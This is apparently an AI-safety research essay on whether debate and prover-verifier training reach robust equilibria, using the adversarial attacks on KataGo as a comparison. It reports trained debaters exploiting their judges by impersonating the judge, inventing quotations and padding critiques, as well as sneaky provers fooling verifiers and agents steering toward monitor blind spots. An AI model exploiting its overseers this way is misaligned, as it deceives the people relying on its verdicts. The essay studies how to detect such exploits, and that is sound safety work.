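Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and an average of 1 percent, or ten, are bad. If sabotage takes at least 100 bad actions, the chance of sabotage in any run is at most 10/100, or 10 percent, even if bad actions cluster. If a single bad action is enough, the same calculation gives no useful limit.

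The imagined company limits the damage further by running the agent in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and resetting everything afterwards. The only output is a research paper, which must first pass several debates about its accuracy. Repeating the debate helps against occasional mistakes, but an argument that reliably fools the judge would pass every time. The company also keeps training the agent by debate while it is in use, so that its error rate doesn't rise when it is given new kinds of tasks.

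*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases in general for justifying a system after developers have built it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce risks throughout a system's life. This criticism seems less damaging to Buhl and colleagues' safety case, because it covers both the training method and continued training during use.

Their argument doesn't hold where a few errors could be catastrophic, since further training can't undo a disaster. A model might also behave well in training and differently once the stakes are real. The authors suggest that the agent propose many possible actions and debate them before taking one, but they don't expect this alone to solve the problem. They hope that carefully restricted systems could do enough useful safety research to help make riskier uses safe.

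## Whether the Go result carries over to oversight games

The attacks on KataGo bear on one step in the argument for debate, that training brings the players to an approximate equilibrium. Several researchers have written about parts of this connection, but nobody seems to have set out the whole inference. It can be put like this:

1. Go is an unusually good setting for self-play.
2. Self-play still produced Go programs that were far stronger than any human and lost to opponents trained with a fraction of their compute.
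3. So getting much stronger through self-play is weak evidence that a player is hard to exploit, even in a good setting.
4. Debate is in most ways a worse setting than Go.
5. So if debate training levels off and the answers look sensible, that is weak evidence that it has reached an approximate equilibrium.

There is strong evidence that Go is a good setting for resisting attack. Tseng and colleagues note that Go programs already play far better than people and that an opponent can only choose among a limited set of legal moves. Go is also zero-sum, so a program doesn't have to give up ordinary strength to resist attack, as image classifiers seem to. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda that discusses what the attacks might mean for AI safety, FAR AI says the team chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit,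 partly because search finds optimal play if it runs for long enough.

Further training might not remove KataGo's weaknesses, even though it is still getting stronger. The Go programs that Tseng's team trained showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable to rings as they improved, and self-play can level off with a weakness in place if it stops visiting the positions that would expose it. A supporter of debate therefore can't assume that KataGo's weaknesses come only from unfinished training.

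How reassuring a plateau is depends on how often training levels off away from equilibrium. Suppose debate training would level off 95 percent of the time if it were near equilibrium and 80 percent of the time if it were stuck elsewhere. Someone who thought both situations equally likely beforehand should put the chance of being near equilibrium at 54 percent after seeing a plateau. These numbers are invented, but Go gives some reason to think that the real rate of plateaus away from equilibrium isn't small.

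The Go result casts doubt on the practical conclusion of Brown-Cohen and colleagues that developers can train debaters with standard methods that converge to the right equilibrium. It does not affect the proofs that honest answers win in equilibrium. A perfect Go player with the winning colour never loses, even though KataGo lost 97 percent of its games. *AI safety via debate* also treats the honesty of nearly optimal play and the ability of training to find such play as separate questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument and the right answers comes out ahead on average against any estimator, whatever the estimator's computing power.

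### Three ways to reach a wrong verdict

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate debate with a large software change that Alice writes and Bob reviews. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value, Alice defends it, and the dispute narrows until the judge only has to check which version of a library the live system uses. A debate like this could go wrong in three different ways.

An honest player can lose. For example, Alice's code is correct, but Bob alleges a bug in a part of the library that she understands poorly, and she answers badly. The judge reasons sensibly from her answer and rejects the code.

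A dishonest player can go unpunished. Bob doesn't notice the bug in the code, so the judge never hears about it. Alice may not know about the bug either. She counts as dishonest only in the sense used by Buhl and colleagues, who define honesty as giving correct answers.

A judge can be fooled. Bob finds the bug and explains it clearly, but Alice's reply sounds better and the judge believes her.

In the cyclic attack, KataGo loses a game it was winning against an opponent that plays badly, because it wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe. In self-play, this mistake can go unpunished, since both copies of KataGo evaluate the ring as safe and neither tries to capture it. This does little harm in a self-play game, because the ring survives and the final score is correct. But in a debate, the unpunished mistake may be the answer that people go on to use.

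Go provides much less evidence about whether judges can be fooled, because the rules determine the winner. The closest cases involve the scoring. The pass attack won games that human players would have awarded to KataGo, and one adversary learned to drag games out until the program scored an unfinished board. In both cases, the adversary exploited a gap between what the scoring rewarded and what people would call good Go.

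Reaching a true equilibrium would limit the first two problems, at least where some feasible strategy could have saved the honest player or exposed the mistake. It wouldn't help with the third, because using an argument that reliably fools the judge is good play, and better training will find it sooner. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* raises this concern, noting that the judge normally stays fixed while the debaters learn to persuade it. In Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails*, trained agents did learn to exploit the estimator that evaluated them.

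### Steering towards a rare mistake

Supporters of debate have used Go to explain why a short debate can settle a complicated question. *AI safety via debate* and Buhl and colleagues both point out that a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though it follows only one path through an enormous game tree. *AI safety via debate* adds that an amateur who watches two professionals play one game can reasonably guess that the winner is better. But an amateur who made the same guess after watching the cyclic adversary beat KataGo would be badly wrong. A single game is good evidence about the tree only if neither player has steered towards a part of it that the other misjudges.

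Take the earlier example of a program that makes a losing mistake in one position in a million. In a 250-move game against a copy of itself, the chance that at least one of these positions comes up is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^250 ≈ 0.00025,

or 0.025 percent, which is about one game in 4,000. An opponent who can reach one of these positions whatever the program plays makes it lose this way about 4,000 times as often.

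Similarly, notable rings come up in top professional play only every few years and usually make the Go news, according to David Wu's comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. But the cyclic adversary produced rings often enough to win 97 percent of its games. Another commenter observed that KataGo's learned concept of liberties matches the real one almost everywhere in normal play, but an opponent can amplify the small differences into a winning strategy.

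A true ε-equilibrium limits this kind of weakness, because no player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy, including one that steers the game toward positions the opponent misplays. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, two copies of a program average 0 against each other. An opponent that steers to a misplayed position and wins in a share s of games, and breaks even in the rest, averages s. In an ε-equilibrium, s can therefore be at most ε.

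The average error in training sets no such limit, because it covers only positions that the current players reach. A program could lose one self-play game in 4,000 to these mistakes and still have an s of 1.

Buhl and colleagues use the stronger standard. In their safety case, training has reached equilibrium when neither debater could improve its expected payoff by switching to a different policy, where a policy covers everything the model does in all its debates. They propose diminishing returns and reasonable-looking answers as evidence of convergence, but this evidence comes from debates between the current models and could look much the same whether s was close to 0 or close to 1.

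Prover–estimator debate leaves very little room for such weaknesses. In the earlier example, ε had to be below about 0.0000024, so a trick that won Alice one extra point on one question in 400,000 would already reach that limit.

### How much a debater can steer

Neither debater chooses the question in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that questions come from a fixed distribution, and their guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over that distribution. A debater can still steer the debate once the question is set, as the cyclic adversary steered Go games that all began with an empty board.

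The rules of a debate determine who can steer it towards a particular claim. In the prime-counting example, Alice could present her claim in a way that made the false part hard to recognise, but she couldn't keep Bob away from that part because he chose which one to examine. In prover–estimator debate, Alice both divides the claim and chooses which part to pursue. If she does this six times, with ten parts each time, she can reach any of a million final claims. Suppose Bob is badly wrong about only one of them. A debate that followed a random path would reach that claim one time in a million, but Alice can reach it in six choices if she knows where it is.

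Alice would also have a strong incentive to steer the game toward Bob's mistakes. In the final round, her reward depends on the gap between Bob's probability and the human verdict. If Bob gives a false claim a 99 percent chance of being true, Alice can bet that this is too high and win 0.99 points. With ρ = 4 and six levels of splitting, the reward for answering the original question correctly is only 1/16,384 of a point. So if Bob is exploitable, Alice can gain much more by finding his mistakes than by answering correctly, even if she has to give a wrong answer to reach one.

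The theorem requires a Bob whose mistakes Alice can't find often enough to profit from them. The KataGo example shows why it matters whether training produces such a Bob. But Bob has some protections that KataGo lacked. Alice's parts have to support her answer, and Bob can limit his losses on a claim he doesn't understand by giving it a middling probability, whereas KataGo had to choose a move even in positions it misunderstood.

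An AI agent may have more influence over the situations it faces than a system that answers separate questions. In Buhl and colleagues' scenario, the agent does research for hours, and debates check whether each action was the right next step. The agent's earlier actions determine what the later debates are about, so an agent with a low error rate in training could steer into situations where debate misses its mistakes, much as the adversary led KataGo from an ordinary opening into a ring. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training to keep the error rate from rising in such situations.

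### Reasons to worry less

A program that makes one fatal mistake loses the game, but an AI system that is sometimes wrong can still do useful work safely. Buhl and colleagues give a bound for low-stakes settings. Over T decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is at most on the order of

D · k · √T + D · ε′ · T.

Here D is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ε′ is the error rate remaining at the approximate equilibrium. The first term covers mistakes that further training corrects, so it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second covers mistakes that debate doesn't catch. With D = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, both terms equal 10,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million decisions, the first is 100,000 and the second is a million.

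If D is small enough, people might accept such losses, and then debate only has to make the system honest on average. This is probably the best reason not to apply the Go result too directly. But the average has to include the situations the agent creates for itself, so an agent that steers could still raise ε′ well above its training level.

Google DeepMind's alignment team has a more modest aim for debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they use it to make the training rewards based on language models' judgements as accurate as possible, because mistakes in supervision can teach a model to misbehave more widely. By this standard, debate can be worthwhile even if a few exploits remain, as long as it gives a better reward than the judge could give alone.

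Another difference is that KataGo's network stayed frozen during the attacks, while a developer can keep training debaters. In the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes this argument further using the example of a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings and then supplies the reward for training another model. If the second model finds a way to exploit the reward model, people see the resulting outputs and rate them badly, which corrects the reward model. Greenblatt concludes that poor robustness just means more human feedback is needed, and that the reward model only has to be right on average about what the current system does, not about every possible input. He thinks the same applies to debate, and that larger models will need less feedback.

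Adam Gleave, who managed the Go attack project, partly agreed but replied that the extra feedback needed could be enormous. A moderate number of corrections may be enough if the model learns the right general lesson from each one, but the number could grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one. Gleave also pointed out that models remained vulnerable after deliberate training against attacks, and he saw no reason why incidental training against them should work better.

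The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go fit parts of both views. KataGo learned to beat each known adversary quickly and with little compute, as Greenblatt's argument would suggest. But this didn't protect it from the next variant, which is closer to what Gleave feared.

Greenblatt's argument also depends on people not being fooled themselves, as he acknowledges. This is harder to assume for debate, which is meant for questions people can't check on their own. Training can correct KataGo's mistake when it loses a ring of stones, because the score shows that it lost. But if a false answer wins a debate, training rewards it, because the result looks the same as a win for a true answer.

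*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that developers could limit the damage by returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint after updating the overseer, then training it again so that it doesn't keep habits learned by exploiting the old overseer. A large difference between the two trained systems would be a warning sign. With this method, the overseer would only have to avoid being exploited in the same way repeatedly, though developers would still need some way to correct it.

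Language models also start debate training with much broader experience than KataGo, which began with random moves and learned only from self-play. Their pretraining included a great deal of human argument, so they may recognise a bad argument that never came up in their own debates. The FAR AI agenda notes that broad pretraining made image classifiers harder to fool, but that language models of the time were still exploitable after substantial training against attacks. Broad experience helps only if it includes enough of the relevant cases. For example, Ju and colleagues' network learned from human games and still misjudged rings.

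A weakness also does no harm until something exploits it, and a system trained by debate may never face an opponent looking for one when people use it. The FAR AI agenda likewise says that an aligned system isn't necessarily dangerous just because someone could exploit it. It raises more concern about helper systems that supervise another system, because training may reward the other system for exploiting them.

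Debate creates this incentive, since Alice's reward goes up when she beats Bob. Alice doesn't have to intend to exploit him, because ordinary training will reinforce whatever works. In a table of subjective ratings, the agenda therefore rates the risk of exploitation as high for debate and similar methods. It rates the main system's incentive to exploit its overseer as high and its ability as medium. So the absence of an exploiter is much less reassuring about how the system learned than about how people use the finished system.

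### Reasons to worry more

A Go player has about 250 possible moves each turn. A debater who writes 20-word statements from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10,000^20, or 10^80, possible statements. Nearly all are nonsense, but nonsense can still succeed, since reward models have sometimes given gibberish high scores. Training will cover a much smaller share of possible debates than of Go games, and pretraining can make up for this only to the extent that it generalises. Search is also less reliable in debate because it has to predict the judge's decision, whereas in Go it can sometimes reach the end of the game and count the score exactly.

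The judge adds weaknesses that have no real equivalent in Go. People don't have time to judge every training debate, so *AI safety via debate* proposes training a model to predict their verdicts. The debaters can then exploit the model's mistakes as well as people's biases. For example, people tend to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems right. If Alice opens with a false claim that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind.

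Rewarding only wins and losses could make this worse. A Go player who is behind often starts a big, risky fight, because a small chance of winning is better than a narrow but certain loss. According to *AI safety via debate*, a losing debater might try misleading arguments for the same reason. Graded scores could discourage this, but judges would have to make finer judgements. The paper also suggests keeping statements short. Manipulating the judge would then take several turns, and the other debater could object if they noticed it.

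Prover–verifier games have an advantage here when the answers to the training problems are known. If Kirchner and colleagues' verifier accepts a wrong solution, the mistake can be detected, as it can in Go, and the verifier can learn from it. However, their method also resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence, so a verifier could learn to reject every trick it has seen and still accept a wrong solution that uses a new one.

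Debaters may also share blind spots. *AI safety via debate* suggests using the same network for both debaters, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. But then their mistakes are likely to coincide. Suppose Alice gives wrong answers to 5 percent of questions. If Bob misses one in five of her mistakes, 1 percent of her answers are wrong and go unchallenged. If he shares all the misconceptions behind her mistakes, he misses every one, and the debate does no better than Alice alone.

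The paper also proposes letting the debaters see each other's internal activations, which should make deliberate lies easy to discover. This wouldn't help with a mistake both debaters believe. A more promising option might be to start some debates partway through an argument with a known flaw, much as KataGo's developer started some training games from ring positions. But KataGo kept misjudging other kinds of ring, and debaters might likewise learn to spot only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to include.

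Finally, a debater might look for exploits on purpose. The cyclic adversary found its strategy by trial and error, but a capable language model could use what it knows about people's biases to work out which arguments might fool a particular judge. It might also adapt a known trick quickly. Pelrine needed only a few practice games to adapt the ring attack to Leela Zero, and the FAR AI agenda suggests that AI systems could do the same with attacks on their overseers.

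## What trained debaters and provers have shown

Several teams have trained language models to debate or to convince a verifier, and most report that the training helped. But nearly all tested the trained models only against opponents from the same training run. KataGo did very well on that kind of test, then lost to an adversary trained to beat it. For oversight systems, the closest thing to such an attack is part of a 2024 prover–verifier experiment.

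### Verifiers that faced new attackers

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to which they added 100,000 synthetic ones. A single prover played both the helpful and the sneaky role, depending on its prompt. In each round, the team first trained a verifier on a mix of solutions from earlier provers, teaching it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained the prover against that verifier. Both models started every round from their original weights, so only the mix of solutions changed between rounds.

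The sneaky prover needed more training each round to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as correct ones. This could have been a side effect of the two prover roles sharing weights. To check, the team froze each round's verifier and trained new, sneaky-only provers against it for up to 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They tried three rewards: the original one, one that gave the verifier's score only for wrong solutions, and one that gave the verifier's score for any solution.

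Larger verifiers, measured by training compute, held up better against the attacks. After the opening round (round 0), none of the attacks beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size stayed vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

This applies victim-play to an oversight system, and the result is encouraging, but the bar for a successful attack was high. With two of the rewards, at least 95 percent of the prover's solutions had to be wrong, and they had to score as well on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. A trick that worked on a tenth of the problems would have counted as a failure. Kirchner and colleagues also say their attacks are far from complete.

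Resistance to one kind of attack didn't always carry over to another. In a side experiment, the team trained verifiers against provers rewarded only for the verifier's score. The verifiers generally became more resistant to that attack, but their resistance to the other two improved only sometimes. KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence had a similar problem.

The training also had a drawback, which the paper calls a legibility tax. A prover trained only to get the right answer became more accurate, but people with 45 seconds per solution struggled to check its work. The helpful prover gave up some accuracy, but its solutions stayed as easy to check as the original model's. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) is a later attempt to reduce this tax.

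In a pilot study that the team says had design flaws, the sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, although it had trained only against a small model. If the result holds, an exploit that works on an automated judge may also work on the people the judge stands in for.

### Debaters tested against their own checkpoints

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. For each turn, the team sampled two speeches, played the debate out from both, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which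 the team had trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged.

The trained debater won 67 percent of its debates against the average checkpoint and 82.5 percent against the model it started from. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it judged the trained debaters. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy.

These debates relied very little on refutation. Across the checkpoints, the judge was right 77 percent of the time after a debate and 75 percent of the time after reading two arguments written independently. One-turn debates, which allowed no replies, worked just as well as two-turn debates. The training may therefore have taught the models to find good quotations without teaching them to defend an argument against objections. A new opponent that looked for the weak point in each argument would be a much harder test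 than an old checkpoint.

Some evidence suggests that the debaters weren't just exploiting their judge. When a different, untrained model judged the debates, the checkpoints' win rates correlated at 0.98 with those from the original judge. For models trained to persuade without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51. However, both judges were OpenAI models, so they could share some weaknesses.

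In a 2023 update, the AI company Anthropic reported a similar experiment in which it also trained the judge, using the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 percent. The judge's accuracy also depended heavily on how much stronger one debater was than the other. An exploiter defending the wrong answer could therefore lower accuracy much more than one would expect from debates between equals. The update lists an evaluation with deliberately uncooperative models only as a possible next step.

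The most thorough check for convergence so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to play both sides of a debate about competition mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker, frozen judge votes eight times on whether her answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. The training never uses the correct answers.

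Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and her accuracy later fell. With Bob in the game, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without him. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

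A win rate could hold steady in self-play while both players are still changing. The team therefore matched Alice and Bob against versions of each other from slightly earlier and later in training, at most 5 percent of the run apart. After about 40 percent of training, neither player was consistently beating the other's older versions, and there was no clear cycling. But neighbouring versions probably play in much the same way. This check could therefore easily miss a weakness like KataGo's, and nobody trained a new opponent against the finished players.

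Bob also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution when the team used a deliberately weakened judge. The team thinks debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge exploitation an open challenge in its review of debate training.

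The first reinforcement-learning test of prover–estimator debate didn't progress far enough for an exploiter to be necessary. Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about stories, and had a stronger model check the final claims. They updated the estimator five times for each update to the prover, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend.

According to the paper's abstract, the agents settled into degenerate strategies that either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped conveying useful information. The measurements mostly show that the prover barely learned. Its behaviour stayed very close to the original model's, and its average reward was usually negative or near zero. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 percent. In one sample debate, the estimator gave every claim a probability near one half, and the prover's claims had little to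 do with each other.

Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in equilibrium don't guarantee that ordinary training will find the equilibrium. This conclusion fits the theoretical results on learning against an unknown judge, but their experiment is weak evidence for it, because small models, shallow debates and unreliable checking could explain the failure just as well. They didn't measure obfuscated arguments, and they leave training against a frozen estimator to future work.

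### Does the critic need training too?

If an untrained critic is good enough, developers may not need to train two debaters to equilibrium. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. This cost about $500 per question, so the main experiments covered only 28 questions.

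The group imitated training by favouring the samples that did best with the judge, a method known as best-of-N. If someone draws n times at random from N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, the solution ranked r from the bottom comes out with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions, the one the judge scores highest has a 2 percent chance of being selected when n is 1 and about an 18 percent chance when n is 10. Increasing n therefore selects more strongly for solutions that the judge scores highly. The same method can make the critic stronger by favouring the critiques that lower the judge's score most.

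A stronger critic could help the judge tell wrong solutions from correct ones by choosing more damaging critiques. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 after three different critiques, because only the third finds the error, and gives a correct solution 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Both average 0.53, so a critic that picks at random can't separate them. If the critic always picks its most damaging critique, the wrong solution's score drops to 0.1 and the correct one's only to 0.5.

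In an experiment on programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles, adding a critic helped, but making the critic stronger had no measurable effect. On the programming problems and proofs, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy, and an ordinary critic reduced this over-fitting. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points without a critic. Adding a reply from the solution's author helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

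Arcadia Alignment calls the result for stronger critics inconclusive. Selecting more strongly from a fixed set of critiques makes the estimates noisier, which could hide a small benefit. Stronger critics helped on five of the programming problems because they more often worked out an example on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no such example, and stronger selection made the results worse.

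In contrast, Google DeepMind found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, and concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The two results may be compatible, because best-of-N can only select arguments that the original model already writes fairly often, while reinforcement learning can gradually teach Alice tricks that a fixed critic has never seen. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that stronger critics may matter only once the solutions begin to over-fit to the ordinary critic.

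The sampled debates are small enough to calculate each side's best response exactly. But the calculation would cover only 50 solutions and the sampled replies to them, so we would learn little from it about an opponent trained to find something new.

### Attackers and defenders in safety training

Researchers train models with similar games, in which an attacker writes prompts designed to get harmful answers and a defender learns to refuse them while still answering harmless questions.

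*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared self-play with training each side alone. A defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks became almost perfect against them but did badly on unfamiliar ones. The self-play defender was more robust. An attacker trained alone kept beating a fixed defender, though its rewritten prompts often drifted from the original request. Training an attacker against a fixed defender resembles victim-play, but the paper used it to compare training methods, not to attack the finished self-play defender.

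*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the attacker and defender separate weights and allows rewards that aren't exact opposites. Robinson's theorem therefore wouldn't apply, even if the players used fictitious play. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a defender became more robust when it trained against a larger attacker, as measured by four standard sets of attacks.

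Standard attacks are useful for comparing models, but unlike the new adversaries in Go, they don't adapt to the finished defender. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a new attacker against any of these defenders, so the defenders' scores against standard attacks are weak evidence about their distance from equilibrium.

### How a frozen-opponent test would run

Buhl and colleagues propose a test of this kind, freezing Alice and training Bob further. They would take a small fall in Alice's reward as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. A large fall wouldn't prove that she was, since KataGo lost to new adversaries without holding back on purpose.

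To run the test, developers would freeze Alice's weights and keep the judge, the rules and the mix of questions the same. They should also fix the amount of hidden reasoning she can do before answering, because KataGo's results depended heavily on how long it searched, and a debater's may depend on how long it reasons. If one model plays both roles, as in the Google DeepMind experiment, the new Bob also needs his own copy of the weights so that training him doesn't change Alice.

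The new Bob should get the same reward as in the original game, since we want to measure how much he can gain in that game. Like KataGo's adversaries, he should learn only from his own turns.

The developers should then run the test the other way round, with Bob frozen and a new Alice. This matters at least as much for safety, because a false answer gets through when Bob fails to expose it. Suppose the original Alice gets an average reward of 0.80 against the original Bob. A new Bob brings this down to 0.70, and a new Alice gets 0.90 against the original Bob. The NashConv of the original pair is then at least

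0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

Either player could gain at least 0.10 by switching, so the pair can't be an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.10.

The test can reveal large gaps like this one, but it can't confirm that a pair is as close to equilibrium as some theorems require. In the earlier example of prover–estimator debate, ε had to be below about 0.0000024. If the result of a single debate typically varies by half a point, reducing the standard error to that size would take about

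(0.5 / 0.0000024)² ≈ 43 billion debates.

### How much compute the exploiter should get

The attacks on KataGo and its retrained versions used between 5 and 26 percent of their victims' compute. These percentages don't carry over directly to language models, because KataGo learned everything through self-play, whereas a debater has already gone through pretraining, which takes a lot of compute. A new Bob can start from the same pretrained model without repeating that step. A reasonable minimum would be to give him as much compute as the whole debate training run, which might still be a small part of the total compute used to train the model.

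Developers should also record how well the adversary does throughout training, since a single result at the end could mislead. The cyclic adversary was using rings long before it could reliably beat KataGo at high search, so a team that stopped training halfway would probably have thought KataGo was quite robust.

The choice of starting model matters too. Starting from the trained Bob would save time, but he may share Alice's blind spots or keep avoiding the same arguments. Starting from the model before debate training avoids some of these problems, and a different family of models might avoid more. It would be best to try several. Buhl and colleagues also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate how much reward the trained debaters are missing.

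### When the exploiter finds nothing

A failed attack shows only that a particular exploiter didn't find a weakness with a given amount of training. Some retrained versions of KataGo held off one adversary and later lost to another.

An exploiter in debate must also convince the judge. Google DeepMind's team trained Bob with the correct answers available, using solutions from a fixed model that hadn't gone through debate training. Bob learned to judge the solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too noisy or that it changed its verdict too rarely. An exploiter that had found a real flaw in Alice's argument might fail for the same reasons.

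Developers could learn more from a failed attack if they first trained a copy of Alice to make a specific mistake on a few kinds of question and checked whether the exploiter finds it. If exploiters find these planted weaknesses in half of their runs, one failed run against the real Alice should halve the odds that she has a similar weakness. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because planted weaknesses may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves.

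### Telling an exploit of the opponent from an exploit of the judge

Even a successful exploiter can be hard to interpret without the correct answers. Suppose Alice answers 1,000 questions and gets 750 right. The table shows two hypothetical ways a new Bob could reduce her win rate from 80 to 70 percent.

| Alice's opponent | Correct answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Alice's win rate | Wrong verdicts |
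|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 700 of 750 | 100 of 250 | 80% | 150 |
| New Bob who finds real errors | 690 of 750 | 10 of 250 | 70% | 70 |
| New Bob who attacks correct answers | 600 of 750 | 100 of 250 | 70% | 250 |

Alice's reward falls by the same amount whether the new Bob finds real errors or attacks correct answers. Finding real errors makes the verdicts more accurate and shows that the original Bob was letting wrong answers through, while attacking correct answers makes the verdicts less accurate. Only someone who knows the correct answers can tell which is happening.

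A new Alice raises a similar problem, because she might win more often just by being better at mathematics, much as a stronger Go program could beat KataGo without exploiting any special weakness. Developers could search specifically for harmful exploits by rewarding her only when a wrong answer wins, as Kirchner and colleagues did with some of their sneaky provers. This also requires problems with known answers.

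Knowing the correct answer isn't always enough to tell whose mistake decided a debate. If the judge rejects a correct solution, Alice may have defended it badly, or the judge may have been impossible to convince. In the shorter version of Google DeepMind's game, Alice can't reply, so a new Bob can't trick her into a bad response. He can only point out real flaws in her solution or mislead the judge.

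In longer debates, developers could go back to the point where Alice went wrong and let an expert who knows the answer write her next reply. This borrows from the definition of human robustness in Go, where a person takes over from the program for a while. If the expert's reply wins the debate, Bob was exploiting a weakness in Alice. If several good replies all fail, the judge is probably at fault. Repeating the debate with a different judge would be an easier check, though two judges could share the same bias.

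All of this works best on questions with known answers, where people need debate least. Buhl and colleagues warn that results about human judgement in areas like mathematics may not carry over to questions nobody can check. On those questions, a frozen-opponent test could still show that Alice's reward falls, but the developers might not know whether the new Bob had exposed her mistakes or learned to fool the judge, and so whether to use him in further training.
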